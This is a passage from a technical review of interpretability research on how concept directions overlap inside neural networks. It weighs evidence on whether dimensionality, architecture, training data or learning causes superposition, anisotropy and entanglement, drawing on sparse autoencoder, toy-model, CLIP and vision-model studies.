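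In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) fitted autoencoders to the smallest Pythia model and to a copy with random weights but trained token vectors. The autoencoders explained similar shares of the variation in each model (70% to 82% in the trained one and 63% to 80% in the random one). They then paired autoencoder entries that responded to the same tokens and measured how similarly the paired directions were arranged, partly by comparing the distances between them. The similarity was very low, even between corresponding layers.

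On its face, this means that a network with random weights, given the same texts, can't reproduce the pattern of which concepts lie close together in the trained model. But the evidence is thin, because only about 1% of the possible pairs were good enough to compare and the autoencoders were unreliable. When Lan and colleagues fitted two autoencoders to the same trained model from different random starting points, the similarity between corresponding layers averaged only 0.376, on a scale where identical dictionaries score 1.

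In Borobia and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, autoencoder directions from a trained language model had slightly more interference than those from a random copy, whereas Uselis and colleagues found less overlap in trained vision encoders than in a random one. The first study averaged interference over a whole dictionary, while the second measured cosines between a few chosen attributes. The models' starting points probably differ too. A language model begins with random token vectors, which are already about as orthogonal as their number allows, so learning that "dog" resembles "puppy" can only bring vectors together. In images, attributes are already mixed in the same pixels, so a vision model has overlap to remove.

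### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

The results on random transformers also raise a doubt about the autoencoder itself, because its dictionary may be able to score well even if it is largely random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

An autoencoder's encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry responds to an input, and its decoder stores the entries' directions. Korznikov and colleagues tried three restrictions. In the first they fixed the encoder at random values, and in the second they fixed the decoder at random values. In the third, which they called "soft-frozen", they let the decoder's directions move as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

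The soft-frozen autoencoders came close to fully trained ones. In one design, the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variation in activations, against 85% for full training. In another design, its entries scored 0.88 on how well a language model could describe them, against 0.90. The researchers also tested whether autoencoders could help edit one fact without disturbing others, for example by changing the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while keeping French as the language it gives for the city. Full training scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the soft-frozen version matched or exceeded it.

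Training can still change soft-frozen directions substantially, so they are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02, so an alignment of 0.6 is far above chance.

Freezing a part completely is the stricter test, and autoencoders with a frozen part did worse on most measures. They explained 58% of the variation with a frozen random decoder and 60% with a frozen random encoder, and their editing scores were about 0.57 to 0.63. They came closest to full training in a test that uses the single best entry to detect a concept, such as the language or sentiment of a text. At one setting, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training. With more than 70,000 entries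 to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true directions. One of those three designs found only 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design found 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, the fourth design found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

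These experiments on real activations show that a good score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions. They don't test whether the model learned its overlaps, because they all used a trained language model. The cosine between two dictionary entries is a property of the autoencoder, and it measures entanglement in the network only if those entries match directions that the network uses.

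### Recurrent networks with random connections

Researchers can also leave only part of a network untrained. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) does this with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward in an internal memory. In one version, training adjusted all the weights. In the other, called an echo state network, training adjusted only the input and output weights, while the recurrent weights kept their random starting values.

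The task was to infer hidden variables from a series of noisy observations whose probabilities depended on the variables jointly. Guessing the time of day from the light outside is similar, because the light can look the same at noon in winter and in the evening in summer. Someone who keeps separate beliefs about the hour and the season can't represent that these two combinations are likely while noon in summer is not. Schwarcz calls such an observer naive and compares it with an ideal one that tracks every combination.

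With two hidden variables, the fully trained network became as accurate as the ideal observer, while the network with random connections levelled off at the accuracy of the naive observer. The gap remained when Schwarcz gave the random network enough units to have as many trainable weights as the fully trained one. It disappeared when there was only one hidden variable, and so no combination of variables to track.

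Schwarcz then looked for entanglement along the two directions in which the networks' beliefs about the two variables varied most. After one observation, the variables were separate in both networks. After 30 observations, they were still separate in the fully trained network, but in the random one they had become entangled, and the two directions no longer distinguished them.

The number of dimensions can't explain this, because the main comparison used networks of the same size. Random connections aren't the whole explanation either, because the naive observer's beliefs became entangled in the same way, and it has no neurons or connections, only a rule for updating probabilities. Like the random network, it fails to keep track of how the variables interact. The measurements are also of the beliefs that the networks output, so they don't show whether concept directions overlapped in the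 internal activations.

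## Overlap that comes from the training data

Researchers can separate the effect of the training data from that of the training method by changing which features appear in the data, and how often, while keeping the network the same. This is easiest in small artificial networks, such as the toy models Elhage and colleagues used in 2022 to demonstrate superposition.

### Sparsity and superposition

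Their network receives a list x of feature strengths and compresses it into d numbers, fewer than there are features. The activation is h = Wx, where each column of the matrix W is one feature's vector. The network then reconstructs the list as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

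Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features of unequal importance, with two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse enough, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, so they overlapped. Both cases had the same number of features and dimensions, so those numbers can't explain why only the sparse case had superposition.

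A smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose only one dimension is available for two equally important features, each present with probability p = 1 − S. The network could store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average for the second, which gives an expected loss equal to the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Or it could put the two features at opposite ends of the axis, which causes errors only when both are present, for an expected loss of p²/3. Dropping one feature is better when both are always present (a loss of 0.08 against 0.33), but sharing the dimension is better when each is present 10% of the time (0.003 against 0.031). The better strategy switches at p = 4/7, and Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks.

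The switch also depends on the architecture. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features appeared together. Features that never appeared together tended to interfere, usually with negative cosines, because the ReLU removes negative interference. Features that always appeared together got orthogonal directions if there was room. With less room, the network put them side by side, and with less still, it merged them into one direction. So the data affected which features overlapped and the sign of their cosines, but appearing together did not by itself make two features overlap.

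### Forecasting without superposition

A network whose task involves few concepts might not need superposition, and the first premise of the argument from geometry would then be false. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) tested PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as road traffic and electricity use. A single-layer version forecast the weather and electricity data about as well as the published three-layer version, but its error was up to 16% higher on other data.

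Yıldırım fitted sparse autoencoders to a set of 32 to 256 units inside this layer, with dictionaries ranging from half as many entries as units to four times as many. If the units held many concepts in superposition, the largest dictionaries should recover more of them, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions should damage the forecasts less. But the effect on forecasting error differed by only 0.214% on average between the smallest and largest dictionaries. Multiplying the ten most active entries by five shifted the forecasts by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

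These results are consistent with an absence of superposition, but they would also be expected if the forecasts hardly depended on these units. In one of the traffic tests, the small dictionary used an average of 0.3 entries per input, so it used none for about two thirds of the inputs or more, yet forecasting error rose by only 3%. Yıldırım reports that removing the activations altogether does affect the forecasts, but a test this insensitive to the activations' content can't show much about how they store concepts.

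The tested units are also the widest part of the network, with twice as many dimensions as the activations that pass between its components. Yıldırım acknowledges that the pressure towards superposition should be weakest there. Finding no superposition there is therefore only weak evidence that the narrower parts lack it. Still, the study makes it plausible that a network's use of superposition depends on its task, as the toy models suggest.

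### Interference that helps

In most toy models the features are independent, but words in real text are not. Prieto and colleagues argued that "December" can serve as evidence for "Christmas", and tested this idea by training Elhage and colleagues' network on real text. They used the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

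The network's reconstruction of word i can be written as

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is the word's vector and the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference. If the words are independent, interference is noise. If they are correlated, the network can arrange their vectors so that interference supplies part of the correct answer.

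Suppose there are three words, "Christmas", "Easter" and "holiday", and only two dimensions. Every text that mentions Christmas or Easter also contains "holiday", no text mentions both festivals, and "holiday" never appears without one of them. The network can use these vectors:

- holiday: (0.82, 0)
- Christmas: (0.41, 0.71)
- Easter: (0.41, −0.71)

Each vector has a squared length of 2/3. The dot product of "holiday" with either festival is 1/3, and the dot product of the two festivals is −1/3. In a text about Christmas, the readout for "Christmas" is 2/3 from "Christmas" itself plus 1/3 from "holiday", which makes 1. The readout for "holiday" is also 1. The readout for "Easter" is 1/3 from "holiday" minus 1/3 from "Christmas", which makes 0. All three readouts are correct without a ReLU, even though every pair of directions has a cosine of 1/2 or −1/2.

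The arrangement depends on the correlations. If a text contained only "holiday", the readouts for both festivals would be 1/3 instead of 0. A network can suppress these false signals with a negative constant b and a ReLU, but this also weakens the readouts when a text mentions a festival.

Weight decay favours this kind of arrangement because it needs shorter vectors. The squared lengths in the example add up to 2, the number of dimensions. If the network relied on the ReLU to remove interference, each word would need a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths would add up to about 3, the number of words. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the total would be about 1,000 for this arrangement and about 10,000 for the one that relies on the ReLU.

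The experiments fit this account. In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They judged this from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. The text was the same in each case, so the width and weight decay affected whether words overlapped, even though the data determined which words could usefully do so. In Liu, Liu and Gore's experiments, where the features were independent, weight decay made the network drop rare features instead.

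Correlations also explained why the network's vectors for the months formed a circle. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the months formed a circle in the word counts too. A linear readout could recover which months were present, explaining 98% of the variation, although none of their directions were orthogonal.

The network relied more on context to reconstruct rarer words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real texts, its output explained more than half of the variation in whether the word appeared, because words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the readout. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the texts that contained "Beatles". Removing the band members' directions from this network would therefore also remove much of its evidence for "Beatles".

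For some words, interference was not mainly helpful. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for 522 of the most frequent words, but another 4,073 could be recovered well only with a nonlinear one. The network reconstructed many of the remaining words poorly, though even these tended to lie near words with related meanings. A word's position can therefore reflect which words it usually appears with, even when the network can't reconstruct whether the word is present.

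### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov and colleagues would call the overlap of "December" and "Christmas" in this network structural interference, because it reflects a relationship between the words. If the network had packed two unrelated words together, the interference would be incidental.

The angles alone don't show which kind of interference is present. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails lie at opposite ends of a separate axis. But Elhage and colleagues' network would also put three unrelated, equally important sparse features in a triangle if it had only two dimensions to store them in. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know how the concepts occur in the data, or what happens to the triangle when the network has more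 dimensions.

Structure can also arise without any correlation between inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. The network still arranged the cities as a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of the rest.

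The network used this map to answer. When the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions in the cities' vectors, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed just those two directions, it fell to 22%. The map came from training on the correct answers, which are easy to compute by subtracting coordinates. So the task can produce a meaningful arrangement even when co-occurrence can't explain it.

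### Overlap that follows human associations

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a large language model or of how often they occur together, but researchers can test whether overlaps follow meaning by comparing them with people's associations. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They analyzed 360 words and 32 scales, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

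They built an axis for each scale in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The good–bad axis, for instance, was the average difference between the vectors for ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible". The words' positions along the axes correlated with the human ratings, at just over 0.3 for the weakest scale and above 0.8 for the strongest. Two axes also tended to overlap when people's ratings on those scales were correlated. If people rated beautiful things as soft, the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard axes tended to have a positive cosine.

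Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the amount of overlap only with perfect orthogonality, not with a control set of arbitrary axes. If the 32 axes were perpendicular, any three of their directions would account for 9.4% of the axes' variation. The top three directions accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If all the axes are scaled to the same length, these figures imply a typical cosine of at least about 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger. Random directions in spaces of the same width would have typical cosines of 0.018 and 0.011, so the number of units can't explain the overlap.

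A harder test would compare Kozlowski and Boutyline's 32 scales with axes made from unrelated pairs, such as "piano" minus "bread". If the activations were concentrated in a few dimensions, these arbitrary axes might overlap just as much as the scales do. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the overlap is specific to the scales. But a low effective dimension alone would not make the overlaps match human associations, because shuffling the names of the axes would destroy the match without changing the effective dimension.

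The most likely link between the survey and the models is text written by people with similar associations, since the models were never given the survey. But the match doesn't prove that co-occurrence in text caused the overlap, because the models also had further training to follow instructions, which could have affected the axes. Only training models on altered text could distinguish between these explanations.

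Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered the models by adding one axis to the activations for a word such as "piano". They asked whether the model associated the word more with, say, "soft" or "hard". Steering along one axis also shifted the word on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. These unintended shifts were much smaller in the larger model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

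This supports step 4 of the argument from geometry, which goes from overlap to spillover, at least for these concepts. But the overlap may not be the only cause of the spillover. A model that has learned that beautiful things are often soft could infer softness from beauty in its later layers, even if the two axes were orthogonal. Kozlowski and Boutyline did not test whether spillover remains after the overlap is removed. Hahm and colleagues did so for two behaviours and found that it largely remained.

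In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) did include arbitrary concepts. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how well each of six emotions applied to the story so far. They did the same for six genres and six concepts chosen to have no clear relationship. They used the ratings to make a map of each group, placing concepts close together if they applied at similar points in the stories. The map of emotions closely matched one based on human ratings of how pleasant and intense each emotion is.

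Steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness. The distance between two concepts on the map accounted for about 42% of the variation in the size of such effects among emotions (a correlation of 0.65) and 18% among genres (0.42). The map comes from the model's ratings, so these figures show that concepts the model rates similarly also respond similarly to steering, but they don't measure how much the steering vectors overlap.

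For the arbitrary concepts, however, steering had less effect on the intended concept than in the other two groups and more effect on the rest, so spillover doesn't require an obvious relationship in meaning. One possible explanation is that the average for emotions understates how much individual ratings changed, because steering raises some and lowers others, and these changes partly cancel.

### Deriving a hierarchy from word counts

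Nava and Wyart started from the text itself and asked what geometry its word counts should produce. They measured the association between words i and j as

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. If two words appear together as often as chance predicts, M is 0. If they do so three times as often, M is 1. The vectors that word2vec, an older method of learning word vectors, assigns to words have dot products that approximate these values.

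Nava and Wyart found that M falls roughly exponentially with the distance between words in WordNet's hierarchy. For a small hierarchy of organisms, their fitted curve was 1.967e^(−1.235s), where s is the number of steps between two words. If the vectors had exactly these dot products, a parent and child such as "animal" and "bird", one step apart, would have a cosine of e^(−1.235), or 0.29. The cosine would be 0.08 for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and 0.007 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

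This pattern produces more variation along broad distinctions than along narrow ones. For "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", with the cosines above, the variation along the contrast between the two animals and the two plants is 1 + 0.085 − 2 × 0.007, or 1.07. Along the contrast between bird and fish, it is 1 − 0.085, or 0.92. Nava and Wyart prove more generally that in regular branching hierarchies, the directions with the most variation separate the largest branches, and those with less variation separate progressively smaller ones.

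For many sets of 15 words from WordNet, the main directions of variation in both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's token vectors matched the theory's prediction much better than they did after the vectors were shuffled among the words. Shuffling doesn't change the number of vectors or dimensions, so the better match isn't due to either.

The word2vec result is unsurprising, since word2vec's vectors summarise co-occurrence. Gemma is the more important test because it learned by predicting the next token and could have used many other properties of text. But any theory in which words with similar meanings have similar vectors would predict much the same hierarchy. The match shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but not that Gemma learned it that way.

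Nava and Wyart also reproduced Park and colleagues' right angles using vectors built only from the fitted curve. This result is less informative, because averaging over categories can produce right angles without any special mechanism. But it suggests that right angles aren't evidence that a model has a dedicated way of handling hierarchies.

If related concepts overlap because they occur together, independent ones should be close to orthogonal. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, using a simplified model of next-token prediction. In their theory, the objective and gradient descent (the usual way of adjusting the weights) favour a consistent direction for each concept, whatever the architecture. Gradient descent can also make the directions of independent concepts almost orthogonal. In that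 case, learning partly explains the small overlap, although random directions in a high-dimensional space would also be nearly orthogonal.

### Overlap as generalisation

The idea that overlap is useful is older than the theory of superposition. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, where each thing has its own unit, with distributed ones, where each thing is a pattern across many units and similar things can have overlapping patterns. They argued that distributed representations "automatically give rise to generalizations".

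Generalisation works by the same mechanism as spillover. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. A network learns that dogs have sharp teeth by adding the dog vector to the weights of its "sharp teeth" readout. This raises the readout by 1 for dogs and by 0.6 for wolves, although the network has learned nothing about wolves directly. If the vectors were orthogonal, the network would have to learn the fact again for wolves. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes automatic generalisation as an advantage of overlapping patterns.

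The same overlap does harm if the network learns that dogs make good pets, so whether it helps depends on which facts the two concepts share. *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) describes the problem for networks with no layers between input and output. There, the overlap between patterns comes from whatever produces the inputs, and similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. These networks can't learn some tasks in which similar inputs need different outputs. Intermediate layers solve this by forming new representations whose overlaps can suit the task.

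The small networks provide some support for the other view, that overlap is noise that arises only because a network lacks space. Elhage and colleagues' network kept features that appeared together orthogonal when it could. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, the months became nearly orthogonal once the network was wide enough, but the Roman numerals, which also tend to appear together, still overlapped at that width.

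But these networks only had to reproduce their inputs. With a dimension for every word, such a network gains nothing from giving two words similar representations. A language model has to predict the next word. If "cat" and "dog" were equally likely to come next in every context, their token vectors would need the same dot product with every final activation, so they could differ only in directions that no final activation used. In real text, the two words differ in some contexts, such as before "barked", and the model has to separate them there. In the many contexts where either word would do, accurate prediction requires their vectors to have similar dot products with the final activation, even when the model has enough dimensions to keep the vectors apart.

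## What differs between trained models and what they share

Comparing trained models can help separate the effects of geometry from those of learning. If two networks have the same width and represent the same things but differ in how entangled they are, the number of dimensions can't explain the difference. Finding the same overlap in every model is much weaker evidence that geometry causes it, because the models researchers compare usually also share design features and much of their training data. For example, if predicting text makes the vectors for "cat" and "dog" overlap, other language models that learn the same task from similar text should show the same overlap.

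### The narrow cone

In many networks, activations lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs have activations with a large positive cosine similarity. This is called anisotropy. Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 paper *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* found it in three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the activations for two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99.

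Random directions in a high-dimensional space have an average cosine of 0. An average of 0.99 implies an effective dimension of at most 1.02, in a layer with 768 units. High dimensionality therefore can't have produced the cone, and the question is whether the architecture, the data or the training did.

One explanation for the overlap between token vectors is that some tokens are rare. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) attributes this explanation to earlier work. Each training step moves the correct next token's vector towards the final activation and every other token's vector away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so its vector nearly always moves away. If the activations have a nonzero average, the vectors of all the rare tokens drift in the same direction and come to overlap, even if the tokens' meanings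 have nothing in common.

On this account, the data and the training objective together produce the cone. Godey and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, because some language models read single characters or bytes and so have no rare words to push away. These models were also strongly anisotropic in at least one layer, as were most of the speech and image transformers the team tested. In the speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer.

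### Is the cone built into transformers?

Transformers rely on self-attention, in which each position in a text computes a "query" vector and takes its dot product with a "key" vector from every position. These dot products determine how much information the position takes from each of the others. Godey and colleagues suspected that self-attention caused the anisotropy, and most of the convolutional image networks they tested, which don't use it, were isotropic.

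They also found that a single transformer block with random weights produced outputs with a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs. Its queries and keys were already anisotropic, possibly because of how BERT initializes its weights. As a BERT model trained, its average query and average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. At the same time, attention became concentrated on fewer positions.

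Godey and colleagues propose that training favours sharp attention and that the drift helps to produce it. Alignment between the averages can't sharpen attention by itself, because a component that all the keys share adds the same amount to every score for a given query, and attention depends only on the differences between scores. Longer query vectors do sharpen attention, because they magnify those differences.

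This evidence doesn't establish that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. Two of the image transformers, MiT and ViT, had low average cosines throughout, although both use self-attention. The untrained block added only a little anisotropy, and the larger changes came with training. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that its experiments on untrained layers leave out training dynamics.

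Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer gave their 2024 paper the opposite title, *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Their counterexample was the larger Pythia models, whose final activations are isotropic. These are ordinary transformers trained to predict the next token in ordinary text, which includes rare words, so neither self-attention nor rare words is enough to produce a cone at the output. Machina and Mercer traced the isotropy to the last normalisation step, which rescales the activations with learned weights. Because that step comes at the end, a model could still have a cone in its middle layers, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

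Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed ten language models through training to see when the cone forms (*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*). For each layer, they found the few directions along which activations varied most early in training, then measured how strongly the gradients (the signals that tell training how to change the weights) pointed along them. At the last layer of one model, EuroBERT-610m, the gradients had 21 times as much energy per dimension along these directions as along the same number of perpendicular ones. Late in training, the ratio was 1.6. They conclude that training imprints the anisotropy early and then mostly preserves it.

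That pattern isn't uniform, since the ratio at the output of the same model's first block rose from 69 to 256. Part of the effect also comes from how gradients are calculated. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so it is largest along the directions in which the input varies most, even if the error signal is random. A control with scrambled error signals would show how much of the concentration is due to what the model is learning.

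Word frequency seems to matter too. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of common tokens stayed closer to their average position during training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and distance. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. EuroBERT's developers balanced the languages in its training data, and it learned by filling in hidden words, so either the data or the objective could explain the difference.

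### Two cones in image–text models

Image–text models such as CLIP have separate encoders for pictures and captions. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that the outputs of each such encoder form a cone even before training, with an average cosine of about 0.5. The cones appeared even when the inputs were random noise, so they didn't depend on the content of the data.

This is an architectural source, like the shared component that random ReLU layers add. The cone's direction depends on the random weights. The two encoders start with different weights, so pictures and captions begin in different cones, with a gap between them.

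Training CLIP doesn't close the gap between picture and caption vectors, even though it pulls matching pairs together. The form of the loss may explain why. For each picture, the loss depends on the differences between the correct caption's score and the wrong captions' scores. If every picture vector has the component a along some axis, and every caption vector has the component b, that axis adds ab to every score. The differences stay the same, so the loss doesn't directly push the encoders to remove the shared component.

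The shared axis can also indirectly make pictures harder to tell apart, because CLIP scales all its vectors to length 1, so a larger component along that axis leaves smaller components for the differences between pictures. How much this matters depends on the temperature, a number by which the model divides its scores. At CLIP's temperature of about 0.01, a difference of 0.1 between two cosines makes one caption 22,000 times as likely as the other, so small differences are enough. At a temperature of 1, the same difference makes it only 1.1 times as likely. Consistent with this, fine-tuning at higher temperatures narrowed the gap.

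Liang and colleagues also separated the effect of the starting weights from the effect of training. They shifted the untrained encoders' outputs to remove the gap, then trained as usual. A gap formed again, but it was 57% as large as the one that formed without the shift. So the final gap between pictures and captions depends on both the random starting weights and the training objective.

### From activations to concept directions

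Raw activations that cluster in a cone don't necessarily entangle concepts, because computing a concept's direction as a difference of averages cancels the offset the activations share. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work which found that subtracting the average left language models' activations almost perfectly isotropic. Researchers have to measure the concept directions themselves to learn whether they are unevenly spread.

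In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries to a 768-dimensional layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. Most pairs of entries were nearly orthogonal, but more pairs overlapped strongly than among random directions or directions arranged to overlap as little as possible. Some entries formed small, tight clusters, and others formed pairs pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. Fel and colleagues interpret many of these opposite pairs as two poles of one feature.

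The excess overlap is consistent with learning, but the method may have contributed to it. To make the dictionary stable, Fel and colleagues required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations. Any unevenness in the activations therefore carries over to the entries, but not to the random directions they were compared with. An autoencoder fitted in the same way to an untrained copy of DINOv2 would be a fairer comparison.

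Their finding that the 100 entries most useful for a task, such as judging depth, overlap more with one another than randomly chosen entries do calls for similar caution. Choosing entries by usefulness produces some overlap whatever the network learned, because entries that contribute strongly to the same readout tend to point in a similar direction. For example, if two entries each have a cosine of 0.5 with a readout vector and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other will be about 0.25.

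### The same picture from two networks

Comparing networks that do exactly the same thing provides a cleaner test than the comparisons so far, because the networks' outputs don't determine how their internal directions overlap. Suppose a layer in a face-drawing network stores eye size along (1, 0) and mouth width along (0, 1), and the next layer reads each value from its own unit. A second network stores them along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and reads them with the dual basis, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The two networks draw identical faces for every input, although the cosine between the directions is 0 in the first and 0.6 in the second. But if someone raises the second unit's activation by 0.1, only the mouth changes in the first network, while both the mouth and the eyes change in the second.

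Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley found a contrast of this kind in 2025. They started with images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software bred variations on them. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train new networks to draw three of these pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple).

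They then varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, some weights controlled meaningful features, such as how far the mouth opened. In the trained network, changing a weight typically distorted several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the first a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other. This sense is closest to spillover, except that the disturbance is to a weight instead of an activation. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that large models trained in the usual way have the same problem.

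Before comparing the networks, Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered one and gave the trained network the same layers. The two networks therefore had the same number of units, and they drew nearly the same picture, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why only one of them was tangled.

However, the networks also differed in many other ways. The evolved networks began small and gained connections gradually, so many of the weights in their rewritten versions are zero. Their evolution had no fixed target, and people chose which variations survived. The trained networks started with dense random weights and had a finished picture as their target.

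The two networks also differed in something like their training data. A network trained on a single skull image gets no examples of the mouth opening or closing, so nothing in its training shows that the mouth is a separate feature. The evolved network descended from a long series of different pictures, and people could select ancestors whose variations made visual sense. Uselis and colleagues, whose image collections vary each attribute independently, found less overlap in trained encoders than in a random one. So gradient descent doesn't always entangle what it learns, and we can't tell from the skull experiment how much of the entanglement came from gradient descent and how much from learning a single image.

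*Are UFOs Real?*, the follow-up, keeps gradient descent but adds a reward for regular internal patterns. If changing the objective is enough to produce cleaner networks, gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce tangled ones. The hypothesis is harder to test in large models because nobody has an evolved language model to compare with a trained one.

### What 162 vision models have in common

If training can produce different internals for the same output, agreement between models needs an explanation. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how much 162 vision models agree. All but one of the models were trained. They included convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, and varied in objective and dataset.

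Mahner and colleagues showed every model the same 22,248 photographs of objects and recorded how similar each pair of photographs was in the model's second-to-last layer. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 components. Each component gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and one might give high weights to food and low weights to everything else. To compare two models, they paired the models' components one to one and took the squared cosine between the weights in each pair. They corrected these scores for chance by shuffling the photographs, and a corrected score of 1 means a perfect match.

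They ran the same analysis on random noise, on the raw pixels and on untrained versions of the 79 distinct architectures.

| Source of the components | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

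The score for noise is slightly above zero only because the correction turns negative results into zeros. Having the same number of components therefore produces almost no agreement. This is consistent with the shuffled-label argument, because the number of dimensions alone can't determine which photographs go together.

The last row shows that untrained networks agreed with one another at least as much as trained ones did. Their common structure came from passing the same photographs through broadly similar designs, but someone who had looked only at untrained networks could have mistaken it for a mathematical necessity. The low score between untrained and trained networks shows that training replaced most of that structure with a different one. Agreement across models can therefore arise with or without learning, so agreement alone is weak evidence about its cause.

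The components that trained models shared were also more meaningful. Human raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared components, but in only 4% of the most shared. Models with more shared components were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects (a correlation of 0.74). There was no such relationship among untrained networks (0.06). However, untrained networks that agreed more with other untrained networks were better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.67), so matching human judgements isn't a reliable sign of learning.

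The models differed considerably. The most widely shared component scored 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84. Components found in only one model contributed as much to that model's similarities as the shared ones did.

### Shared data as a rival explanation

To find out what produced the agreement, Mahner and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one respect. They found no significant effect of architecture among 64 models trained to classify the same images, though their estimate does not rule out a moderate one. The type of training task mattered more, accounting for about 60% of the variation in scores among models with the same architecture and training images. Models trained to recognise objects or scenes shared the most with other models, and those trained on low-level image tasks shared the least.

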